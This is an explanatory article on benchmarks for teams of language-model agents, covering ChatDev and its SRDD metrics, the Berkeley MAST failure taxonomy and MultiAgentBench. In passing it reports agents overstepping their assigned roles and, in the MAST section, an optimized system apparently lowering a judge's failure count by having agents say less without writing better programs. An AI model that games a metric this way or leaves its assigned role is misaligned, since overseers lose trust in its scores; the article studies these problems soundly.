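# Benchmarks of collaboration and social simulation among language-model agents

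## What these benchmarks try to measure

Since about 2023, researchers have built groups of AI agents that exchange messages with one another, and tested how well these groups work. The agents are programs that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers give a team of agents a shared task, such as writing a piece of software, and grade the result. Others place many agents in a simulated town or social network and assess how closely their behavior resembles that of people.

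### Agents and multi-agent systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action or message, and sees the result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents more briefly as language models using tools in a loop. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a command that runs code. A coding agent might search a project for the word "pandas", receive the line "Found 5 files", and choose its next step based on that result.

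*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a set of possible actions, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. In simplified notation, the agent uses its history *h* to choose an action *a* = π(*h*), the environment returns an observation *o* = *E*(*a*), and the program adds both to *h* before the next step.

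A multi-agent system consists of several language-model agents, often running on the same underlying model, that exchange messages or share an environment. Kim and colleagues count a system with one loop as a single agent, even if it uses many tools or criticizes its own drafts. The coordination protocol sets which agents may talk to each other and which assign work. In a star, one planner assigns work to all the other agents and collects their results. A tree adds planners between the top planner and the workers. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next, and in a graph, any two linked agents can talk directly. Kim and colleagues also count "independent" systems as multi-agent, although their agents never communicate and the program only combines their outputs at the end.

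### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a standard test with three parts: a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and one or more comparison conditions. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), built from 30 algorithmic problems, shows all three in a simple form. In one task, a generator draws random whole numbers, splits them equally among the agents, and asks every agent for the largest number overall. No agent can answer from its own share, so the agents have to exchange information. The scoring rule counts a run as successful only if every agent submits the correct number.

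The comparison condition is a single-agent baseline, meaning the same task given to one agent, which here receives all the numbers at once. From it Liu and colleagues compute a relative coordination cost:

cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

If a lone agent succeeded 80% of the time and a team 60%, the team would lose 25% of the lone agent's performance. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two lost between 15% and 49%. Teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the problems that required more than sending partial results to one collector.

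Another common comparison is the ablation, which removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. For example, a designer who doubts that a "reviewer" agent helps can remove it and score the remaining team on the same tasks.

These design choices also affect later research. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress for the researchers who adopt them, and that scores become distorted once developers optimize for them. A test labeled "collaboration" that rewards something else would therefore pull later work toward that instead.

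### Coordination

The usual definition of coordination comes from Malone and Crowston's survey *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), which defines it as "managing dependencies between activities". In their example, three workers in a workshop need the same machine. They can use it in order of arrival, book time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. The dependency exists only because the workers share a machine, and each of these arrangements is a way to manage it.

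Besides shared resources, Malone and Crowston list dependencies where one activity produces what another consumes, where activities have to happen at the same time, and where someone has to break a goal into subtasks. Agent teams face the same problems. Two programming agents may edit the same file, and a testing agent can do little until the programmer delivers code that runs.

The definition covers rivals as well as partners, since people who bargain must also deal with the effects of each other's choices. Malone and Crowston hoped that ideas would carry over between human and computer systems, but they warned that incentives, motivations and emotions usually matter much more among people. Researchers who use groups of agents to study human coordination have to account for that difference.

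### Teams and simulated societies

In the work on teams, a group succeeds if it completes its task. In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer turn a short description into working software. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts agents through four scenarios with a common goal and two with conflicting goals, a bargaining exercise and the party game Werewolf. Zhu and colleagues call the conflicting-goal scenarios social simulations, but they grade how well the agents perform and do not check whether people would act the same way.

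Work on simulated societies has a different aim. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small simulated town with 25 characters and tried to make them believable, meaning that an observer would find their behavior plausible, whether or not real people would behave that way. They used ablations to test how much the agents' memory, reflection and planning each contributed to believability.

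The two aims can conflict. A team loses no points for solving a problem in a way no human group would try, but a simulated town meant to represent a real one is a worse model if its residents never forget an appointment. Believability doesn't show that a simulation is accurate, because an observer may find a scene plausible that no real town would produce. Researchers who want to use simulations as evidence about people need a stricter check, known as operational validity.

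### Four kinds of score

When a task has a checkable answer, a program can grade it. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes real bug reports from open-source projects and tests each proposed repair. It runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. The grade does not depend on anyone's taste, and anyone can easily repeat the tests.

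Grading by tests is limited because a test checks only what its author thought to write down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never named, so correct repairs without it failed. Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken, some because their tests let incomplete repairs pass.

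Many things that matter in a team have no such test, for example whether a plan was sensible or a message clear. Researchers often leave these to a model judge, a language model that grades the output or behavior of other models. Model judges cost little and can read large amounts of text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five of them, and the best setup matched human preferences on 71.0% of answer pairs at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, a model judge agreed with human raters on 82.6% of judgments, while the raters agreed with one another on 79.3%. The raters could see the judge's written evidence as they worked, though, which may have raised the 82.6% figure.

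Model judges can be swayed by features unrelated to quality. Soumik showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists further biases from earlier studies, including favoritism toward long answers, a judge's own outputs and answers that appeal to authority. It also lists sensitivity to the order of the answers, though the five models Soumik tested showed almost none. A judge that grades teamwork from a transcript could plausibly make the same kind of mistake and reward agents for long, orderly messages that didn't help the team.

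Human raters notice problems that nobody thought to check for. Anthropic's testers found that early versions of its research agents preferred web pages written to rank high in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. The automated grading had missed this. But human evaluation is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of the overhead of coordination in agent teams, four experts labeled the same transcripts. Their agreement when spotting invented values in long chains of reasoning was only 0.398, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

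Researchers can also compare simulated societies with data on real people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds published experiments and puts agents in the place of the human participants. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which check whether the gap between agents and people is smaller than a margin set beforehand. These comparisons let researchers judge a simulation against a record of what people did instead of relying on an observer's impressions.

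A match with human results can mislead. *Bias Cascade* (2026) notes that a model can reach the right outcome by the wrong mechanism, or reproduce the human average while its answers vary far too little. The model may also have trained on the published experiments, in which case it could be recalling their results. OpenAI found this problem in coding, where every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench tasks.

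### Why a team's success does not show coordination

When a team of agents completes a task, any one of them might have been able to do it alone. For *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that researchers often use to test multi-agent systems. In GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, 98% of the sampled tasks were single pieces of work or mainly serial. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the share was 74%. Serial steps depend on one another, but one agent can keep track of them in its own memory, so a team's success on such a task is weak evidence of how well its members worked together.

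Chen and colleagues then built 48 tasks whose branches do depend on one another, and ran four multi-agent systems and one single agent on each of two language models. Only one of the four teams made more progress than the single agent, scoring 22.63% against the single agent's 17.74% on one model and 23.88% against 21.88% on the other. The other three teams stayed below 10% on both models. No system fully solved more than three tasks. Without the single-agent baseline, the best team's score would have looked like evidence for teamwork, even though one agent could make most of that progress alone.

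Teams can also outperform the single-agent baseline. In comparisons by Kim and colleagues, the effect of using several agents ranged from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, to a loss of 70.0% on planning problems in which each step constrains the next.

A team of agents may beat its baseline because it uses more computing power. The number of tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write, is a rough measure of the computing used. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. It also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Its multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about four times as many. A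 single agent given as many tokens as the team might have closed much of the gap, so some researchers compare teams and single agents at equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons for often letting prompts, tools and computing differ at once, and they held all three constant in their own.

A team's success may also be due to the people who designed it. If a script fixes who speaks when, who writes the code and who reviews it, the designer has managed many of the dependencies before the agents start. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, criticizes earlier work for largely measuring success under an engineered structure instead of letting agents organize themselves.

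A model can also do well on tasks but coordinate poorly within a single run. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and Barker, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 earned a strong reward on the basic tasks in ALEM, a game-like world for agent teams, but a much lower one for coordination.

### Four dimensions for auditing a benchmark

One response is to report more than success. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for training agent teams, proposes four dimensions for checking whether a benchmark measures coordination.

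| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the system gets the right result | Share of tasks solved |
| Parallelism efficiency | Whether dividing the work saves time | Time for serial work ÷ time for the team |
| Collaboration quality | Whether communication is useful and settles disagreements | Duplicate messages ÷ all messages between agents |
| Protocol overhead | What it costs to run the team, and how far errors spread | Tokens spent on managing and messaging ÷ all tokens |

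Zhang calls a benchmark native to multi-agent systems if it reports at least three of the four. Most benchmarks in the survey report only task success, and Zhang objects that these "reward compute, not coordination". A system can raise its success rate by having more agents try the problem or by organizing them better, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

A high parallelism score is weak evidence of coordination on its own, because agents that work on unrelated parts of a job can finish much faster than one agent while managing hardly any dependencies beyond the initial split. Measuring duplicate messages requires a person or a model to decide which messages count as duplicates, and a model judge's biases would affect the measure of collaboration quality. Protocol overhead is easier to count, but a low figure may only mean that the agents barely communicated.

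Zhang's conclusion about the field is based on 84 works that one researcher selected and labeled by hand, with a cutoff of May 4, 2026. Zhang does not claim the selection is complete. No open benchmark in it covered all four dimensions. MultiAgentBench came closest, measuring task success in every scenario and partially measuring parallelism and collaboration in some.

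## ChatDev: a simulated software company

ChatDev imitates a small software company. A user types a short request, such as one for the board game Gomoku, and agents with job titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester turn it into a program. Qian and colleagues released the system with a set of test requests and a way of scoring the results, and later researchers have reused all three. ChatDev scored far higher than two rival systems. Qian and colleagues credit cooperation between the agents, but their own experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation. A later study that checked whether the programs were correct found that ChatDev failed most of the study's tasks.

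### How the agents divide the work

ChatDev follows the traditional waterfall model of software development, in which each phase ends before the next begins. In the design phase, the chief executive and the chief technology officer agree on what to build. In the coding phase, a programmer writes a first version and then fills in the missing parts. The testing phase starts with a code review, in which a reviewer reads the code without running it, and ends with a system test, in which a tester runs the program and reports the errors. These five subtasks form what Qian and colleagues call a chat chain.

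Two agents work on each subtask, an instructor that gives directions and an assistant that carries them out and replies. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. A system prompt covers the agent's role, the goal of the subtask, the tools it may use, the rules of the conversation and when to stop. Qian and colleagues needed these rules because two models chatting without them tend to swap roles, repeat instructions or send replies with no substance.

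A subtask ends after 10 rounds of conversation, or earlier if two code modifications in a row change nothing. When the two agents agree, the assistant marks its reply as the solution and ChatDev extracts it.

Agents can see their whole conversation within a phase, but ChatDev passes only the solutions to the next phase. It does this because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and because Qian and colleagues wanted each pair of agents to concentrate on its own job. As a result, the reasons behind a decision get lost. A programmer agent receives the design but not the discussion that led to it, so it cannot distinguish the important features from the incidental ones.

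The last mechanism, communicative dehallucination, targets code that is incomplete, does not run or does not match the request. Qian and colleagues call these faults coding hallucinations and trace many of them to vague instructions. Normally the assistant responds directly to the instructor's instruction. With dehallucination, the assistant first asks for details, such as the exact name of an outside software library and the part of it to use, and changes the code only after the instructor replies. Each exchange deals with one concrete problem, so the method takes more rounds. ChatDev uses it during code completion, code review and system testing.

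ChatDev's agents decide little about how to organize themselves, because the workflow sets in advance who works first, who reviews whom and what each agent sees. *ChatDev 2.0* (Yao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the original workflow as a diagram on a platform for designing agent teams. The rebuilt version required 26 components, 54 connections and 178 settings.

### SRDD and its four metrics

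Qian and colleagues found no public collection of software requests suited to testing such agents, so they built one, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD). They took descriptions of existing software as examples, had a language model generate more, and refined the output with human guidance. The categories come from app stores and software catalogs: Ubuntu, Google Play, the Microsoft Store and the Apple Store. SRDD contains 1,200 requests, 30 in each of 40 subcategories, which are grouped into Education, Work, Life, Game and Creation.

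*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes SRDD as the most frequently used benchmark of its kind. Researchers were still using it in late 2026, for example to study agents that overstep their assigned roles (*Mind Your Own Role*, 2026).

SRDD contains requests but no tests. Qian and colleagues argue that writing test cases for whole programs is often impractical, especially for programs with complex interfaces, frequent user input or unpredictable behavior. They use four metrics instead:

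- **Completeness** is the share of generated programs with no placeholder code, such as a function that the programmer left empty for later.
- **Executability** is the share of programs that compile and run.
- **Consistency** is the similarity between the request and the code. An embedding model converts each of them into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Qian and colleagues remove the comments from the code first, because a comment that repeats the request would raise the score.
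- **Quality** is the product of the other three.

The ChatDev paper compares ChatDev with two other systems, all running on ChatGPT-3.5. GPT-Engineer is a single agent that writes the whole project in one step. MetaGPT is a team whose agents have roles, like ChatDev's, but follow fixed instructions written by human experts.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
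| GPT-Engineer | 0.5022 | 0.3583 | 0.7887 | 0.1419 |
| MetaGPT | 0.4834 | 0.4145 | 0.7601 | 0.1523 |
| ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |

For ChatDev, the calculation is

0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953

and for GPT-Engineer it is

0.5022 × 0.3583 × 0.7887 = 0.1419

ChatDev's quality is therefore about 2.8 times GPT-Engineer's. Because quality is the product of the three metrics, that ratio splits into factors of 1.12 for completeness, 2.46 for executability and 1.02 for consistency. If GPT-Engineer's programs had run as often as ChatDev's and nothing else had changed, its quality would have been 0.35, which is most of the way to ChatDev's score. Executability also accounts for most of the gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT, with a factor of 2.12.

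Multiplying the metrics also makes ChatDev's lead look larger than averaging them would. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) uses the same three metrics on SRDD but defines quality as their mean. By that definition ChatDev would score 0.75 and GPT-Engineer 0.55, a ratio of less than 1.4. Qian and colleagues note that averaging gives similar trends, and ChatDev still ranks above the other two. But a paper that reports only "SRDD quality" could mean either the product or the mean.

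### What the metrics leave out

None of the metrics measures whether a program does what the user asked. Suppose a user asks for a chess game and gets a program that opens a window, draws a board and lets any piece move anywhere. The program has no placeholders and it runs, so it gets full marks for completeness and executability. Only consistency compares the program with the request, and its score would probably be high because the code contains words like "board", "knight" and "move".

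Consistency is a poor measure of whether a program meets the request, because it varies little between very different programs and can rise even as more of them fail to run. ChatDev's lead over GPT-Engineer on this metric was 0.0134, the only one of its leads over either system that was not statistically significant. Yin and colleagues found similarly small differences when they ran seven newer agent frameworks on all 1,200 requests with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. One of them, SE-Agent, revises its approach over several rounds. In its first round, 90% of the programs ran and consistency was 0.71. By the third round, only 26% ran, but consistency had risen to 0.79, the same as for OpenHands, a framework whose programs all ran.

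The consistency score also depends on the embedding model. Qian and colleagues' scoring script uses OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which gives values around 0.8. *UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) uses CodeBERT instead and reports values from 0.91 to 0.93. Replacing ChatDev's 0.8021 with 0.926 would raise its quality score from 0.3953 to 0.4563 without any change to the software.

Completeness has a different weakness, because it is scored by checking the code for signs of unfinished work. OpenHands scored only 0.60 on completeness, although all its programs ran. Some may have been unfinished, but a simple search for placeholders could also penalize harmless lines. In Python, for example, programmers use `pass`, which marks a block that does nothing, in finished code as well as in stubs.

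Qian and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that people may overestimate what such agents can do, since the agents often implement only simple logic. A vague request for a Snake game produces a basic one, and a request for an information management system may produce a program that uses values written into the code instead of a database. They consider the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications. They also say that future evaluations should cover functionality, robustness, safety and ease of use, and that using several agents takes more tokens and time and has a greater environmental impact.

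### What people and GPT-4 preferred

Qian and colleagues also asked human judges and GPT-4 which of two programs written for the same request was better. These comparisons could in principle catch problems that the metrics miss, such as a game with the wrong rules. The human judges saw the programs in random order, and the GPT-4 setup included a correction for position bias.

| ChatDev compared with | Judge | ChatDev preferred | Other system preferred | Draw |
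|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | GPT-4 | 77.08% | 22.50% | 0.42% |
| GPT-Engineer | People | 90.16% | 9.18% | 0.66% |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4 | 57.08% | 37.50% | 5.42% |
| MetaGPT | People | 88.00% | 7.92% | 4.08% |

ChatDev won every comparison, but its margin depended on whether people or GPT-4 judged. GPT-4 preferred it to MetaGPT by a modest margin, while people chose it 31 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did, which gave it a wide lead.

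Graphical interfaces may account for part of the human preference. ChatDev's programmer agent was instructed to prefer them, and a program with windows and buttons is easier to like than one that runs in a text terminal. The preference is also relative, so the preferred program may still fail to do what the user wanted.

The comparison was not equal in computing either. ChatDev used 22,949 tokens per program on average, more than three times the 7,183 used by the single-agent GPT-Engineer. With the same number of tokens, GPT-Engineer could have written three versions and kept one that ran. ChatDev also took longer, 148 seconds against 16, and wrote about twice as many lines of code, 144 against 70. Qian and colleagues treat the longer programs as a possible advantage, because the agents sometimes added useful unrequested features, such as a graphical interface or rising difficulty in a game.

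Token use does not explain ChatDev's lead over MetaGPT, though. MetaGPT used 29,279 tokens, more than ChatDev, but scored less than half as high on quality.

### Teamwork or better prompts?

To find out which parts of ChatDev mattered, Qian and colleagues stopped the process after each stage and, in separate runs, removed dehallucination or the role descriptions.

| Version | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
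|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after writing code | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.2512 |
| Stop after completing code | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.3690 |
| Stop after code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.3717 |
| Full ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.3953 |
| Full, without dehallucination | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.3094 |
| Full, without role descriptions | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.2212 |

Most of ChatDev's advantage over GPT-Engineer in executability was already there when the programmer finished the first version, with 77% of programs running compared with GPT-Engineer's 36%. Completion, review and testing together added 11 points. The agents did most of their talking during review, but quality hardly changed in that phase, going from 0.3690 to 0.3717. After review, more programs ran, but more also contained placeholders.

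Removing the role descriptions reduced quality the most, to 0.2212, even though the agents still worked in pairs, in the same order and with the same stopping rule. A version that had roles but stopped before any review or testing scored higher. Qian and colleagues conclude that roles are important for getting good responses from language models, and they see the result as evidence of how much cooperation between agents affects software quality.

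The second part does not follow, because the role descriptions included instructions about the work itself. The programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote only command-line programs. The reviewer's role described someone careful about finding bugs, and without it the reviewer made vague, high-level comments. A single agent could be given the same instructions and would need them too, so removing them tests whether agents need good instructions.

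A better test would give one agent all the role descriptions, the same five subtasks and the same number of tokens. Qian and colleagues did not run this test. Comparing ChatDev with GPT-Engineer does not isolate the effect of using several agents, because the two systems also differ in their prompts, number of steps and budget.

The effect of dehallucination is better evidence that conversation helps, since dehallucination changes how the agents talk and not what they know about their jobs. Without it, quality dropped from 0.3953 to 0.3094, mostly because completeness fell. MetaGPT's low score also suggests that not every set of roles works as well. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to dialogue, because ChatDev's agents propose and revise solutions freely while MetaGPT's follow fixed instructions. But the two systems also have different prompts, and the experiment does not separate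 the effect of the prompts from that of dialogue.

Most of the errors the agents repaired were simple. In system testing, 45.76% were missing modules, and another 30.5% were undefined names and failed imports. The Python interpreter's error message names the missing item in each case, so a single agent that could run its own code could fix these errors without a tester. In code review, the most common topic was unimplemented methods, at 34.85% of the discussion.

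A role description doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to its role. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* counts a test case as overstepping if an agent leaves its assigned role at least once in 10 turns, and fine-tunes ChatDev's chief executive and chief product officer agents to overstep less often. If agents do one another's jobs, a label such as "reviewer" is weak evidence that the work was divided.

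### Reruns on newer models

The 2023 scores are for ChatDev running on ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old and much weaker than today's models. Other researchers have since used newer models to run the workflow, or to run other agents on the same requests.

| Study | System and model | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | ChatDev, ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |
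| Yao and colleagues | ChatDev, GPT-4o | 0.967 | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.657 |
| Ogunsusi and colleagues | ChatDev workflow, Gemma 2 9B | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.914 | 0.557 |
| Ogunsusi and colleagues | ChatDev workflow, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.926 | 0.578 |
| Yin and colleagues | OpenHands (single agent), DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

With GPT-4o, nearly all of ChatDev's programs were free of placeholders, but slightly fewer of them ran than in 2023. The whole improvement therefore came from completeness, which is now close to its maximum. A stronger model could improve little on the same four metrics, except by reducing the 16% of programs that did not run. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this rerun, published in September 2026, does not show how ChatDev performs with a current frontier model.

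Ogunsusi and colleagues added a step to ChatDev that estimates how uncertain an agent's answer is and searches the web when the uncertainty is high. They report a quality of 0.649 with Qwen2.5-Coder, against 0.395 for ChatDev. The two scores are not directly comparable. The ChatDev figure matches the original one from ChatGPT-3.5, so the two systems ran on different models, and their consistency scores came from different embedding models. The fair comparison is with their own version without the uncertainty step, which scored 0.578 with Qwen2.5-Coder. The step added 0.071 with that model and 0.039 with Gemma 2.

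The results of Yin and colleagues bear more directly on whether a team helps. They tested seven frameworks on a dataset built to demonstrate a simulated company. The two that use several agents, AgentOrchestra and OWL, both scored 0.36, while the five that they class as single-agent scored between 0.39 and 0.47 (counting only the first round of SE-Agent). AgentOrchestra, which used four agents for these tasks, cost $292.01 to run, compared with $39.98 for OpenHands. The frameworks differ in too many ways to attribute these differences to the number of agents alone.

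### The Berkeley study of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether the finished programs are correct, which SRDD does not measure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* starts from the observation that teams of agents often gain little on popular benchmarks. For ChatDev and MetaGPT, they used ProgramDev, their own set of tasks that ask for small complete programs, such as a two-player chess game.

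In the first version of the study, ChatDev solved 25.0% of the ProgramDev tasks and MetaGPT 66.0%. In a later version the figures were 33.3% and 40.0%. The researchers ran the systems they studied on GPT-4o and Claude 3, not ChatGPT-3.5. MetaGPT did better in both versions, whereas on SRDD ChatDev's quality was 2.6 times MetaGPT's. The two comparisons used different tasks and models, and the change in MetaGPT's score between versions suggests that the results depend heavily on the setup. Still, the reversal is consistent with the suspicion that a program can score well on SRDD without being correct.

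The study's main product is a catalog of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers used grounded theory, a social science method that develops categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. Expert annotators read 150 traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did. The traces are long, averaging more than 15,000 lines each in an earlier version of the study. The annotators refined the categories until they could apply them consistently, and ended with 14 failure modes.

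Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree half the time by guessing, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. That is far better than the agreement among the experts in *The Collaboration Tax*.

The 14 modes fall into three groups. The shares below are of all failures found, not of failed runs, and come from an earlier version of the study with 200 traces.

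| Group | Examples of failure modes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring explicit instructions in the task; repeating steps | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; drifting from the task | 36.94% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; approving wrong output | 21.30% |

Some failure modes match weaknesses that ChatDev's designers had tried to prevent. Dehallucination is meant to make the assistant ask for clarification, and the tester is meant to catch wrong output. Fewer than four in ten failures concerned how agents dealt with one another. Many of the others, such as ignoring an instruction or stopping too soon, could also happen with a single agent.

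Cemri and colleagues then built a model judge to apply the 14 modes automatically, and released more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems. The traces cover coding, mathematics and general tasks, and the models used include GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The kappa of 0.88 measures agreement among the human annotators. The judge agreed closely with them, but most labels in the larger collection depend on the judge's accuracy.

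### Attempts at a fix

The researchers tried two repairs on ChatDev. They rewrote the role prompts so that agents would respect the hierarchy and stay in their roles. Then they changed the structure from a one-way sequence to a graph with loops, so that work could return to an earlier stage. ChatDev improved by 15.6 percentage points but still failed more than half of the tasks. They also tested a clearer prompt and a new division of roles in a second system, AG2, on 200 school-level math problems. They concluded that simple fixes are not enough and that reliable teams need deeper changes in design.

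*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) automated the search for a better design. A program repeatedly altered a multi-agent programming system and scored each version with MAST's model judge as 1 ÷ (1 + number of failures found). The original system solved 40% of the ProgramDev tasks. It solved 47% after a search that could change the agents' definitions and communication, and 53% after one that could add new checks. After a third search, which could also change the number and types of agents, it solved 30%.

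That last result shows a risk of using MAST as a target. The judge counts visible mistakes in the conversation, so a system can lower the count without writing better programs, for example by having its agents attempt or say less. The drop may have other causes, since the three searches differed in what they could change, but a low failure count does not show that a program works.

How much the failures are due to the design and how much to the model is still in dispute. Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people build these systems, not only from the limits of the models. Their modest success with better prompts and a better structure partly supports this. The GPT-4o rerun suggests that the model matters more, because the share of programs without placeholders rose from 56% to 97% when a newer model ran the same workflow.

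*MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, shows how a model's limits can be mistaken for a team's failure. AgentVerse, one of the systems it includes, requires a model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, incorrectly formatted output caused 52.89% of the failures on a set of exam questions and 57.44% of those on a set of math problems. Those runs produced no final answer to grade.

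*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that MAST describes failures after the fact, so it cannot be used to predict which of the 14 failures a system will have from its design alone. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a separate list of failure modes for each system from that system's traces, although MAST remained a strong baseline in the paper's experiments.

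Failures should also be counted in successful runs, since agents may repeat steps or ignore one another and still finish the job. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes a newer taxonomy for communication alone, lists among its limits that it used only runs with incorrect results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of agents that investigate and diagnose problems. It applied MAST's categories to three models and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest failures and was also more accurate at diagnosis.

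Verification is also a weakness in ChatDev's design. Its tester relies on runtime errors, and a chess game that allows illegal moves may never produce one.

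## MultiAgentBench: scoring teamwork in six scenarios

ChatDev's metrics measure only the finished program, not how well the agents worked together. In MultiAgentBench, Zhu and colleagues tried to measure both the result and the teamwork. They ran teams of agents through six scenarios and scored the result, the communication, the planning and each agent's contribution. Their data give little support to the teamwork scores. In four of the six scenarios, models with higher coordination scores tended to get worse results, and the contribution score falls when a team divides its work efficiently.

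### The six scenarios

The agents share a goal in every scenario except Werewolf and bargaining.

| Scenario | What the agents do | What determines the task score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a proposal for a new research project | A model judge |
| Minecraft | Build a structure from a written plan | The share of blocks placed correctly |
| Database | Find out why a database is slow | Whether the team names the true cause |
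| Coding | Write a program | A five-point rubric |
| Werewolf | Play villagers who try to find hidden werewolves | Points and wins under the game's rules |
| Bargaining | Negotiate over a product as buyers and sellers | A model judge |

**Research.** Each of the 100 tasks starts from a real machine-learning paper. The agents get profiles based on the authors' past work, read the paper's introduction and can search the literature. Together they write a proposal explaining what the problem is, why it matters, why it is hard, why nobody has solved it and how they would approach it. A model judge rates the proposal's innovation, safety and feasibility from 1 to 5. The introduction in the paper's example task already describes a finished method and its results, so the judge has to decide how much the team added.

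**Minecraft.** The agents build one of 100 structures in the block-building game Minecraft. The plan gives the type, position and orientation of every block, and a chest near the starting point holds the materials. Agents can hand blocks to one another or put up a temporary dirt ladder to reach high places. The researchers removed hostile creatures and limited how far the agents could walk. The score is the number of correct blocks divided by the number in the plan.

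**Database.** Five agents examine a database whose performance has dropped. The planner assigns each agent one of five possible causes to investigate, such as a redundant index or many queries waiting for the same lock. Ordinary queries run alongside the harmful ones to make the diagnosis harder. Each case has one true cause, but the team may name two, because one fault can produce the symptoms of another. Two random picks out of five would include the true cause 40% of the time.

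**Coding.** Zhu and colleagues adapted these tasks from SRDD, the dataset that Qian and colleagues built for ChatDev. They used Llama 3 70B to write new tasks that require some coordination, such as designing the data model before writing the features that depend on it. The rubric covers whether the code follows the instructions and runs without errors, as well as its consistency and quality. Solutions that reach 3 out of 5 can earn a bonus for qualities such as innovation. The main text lists coding among the scenarios scored by rules, but no simple rule can measure innovation, so a model probably assigns at least part of the score.

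**Werewolf.** In this party game, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night, and everyone votes by day on whom to expel. Among the villagers, the seer can check one player's identity each night, the witch has one healing potion and one poison, and the guard can protect someone. MultiAgentBench scores only the villagers, because villagers depend on cooperation more than werewolves do. GPT-4o always plays the werewolves, so every model faces the same opponent. Half of the task score is the share of available points that the villagers earn in a single day, for example by keeping the seer alive or expelling a werewolf. The other half is the share of full games they win.
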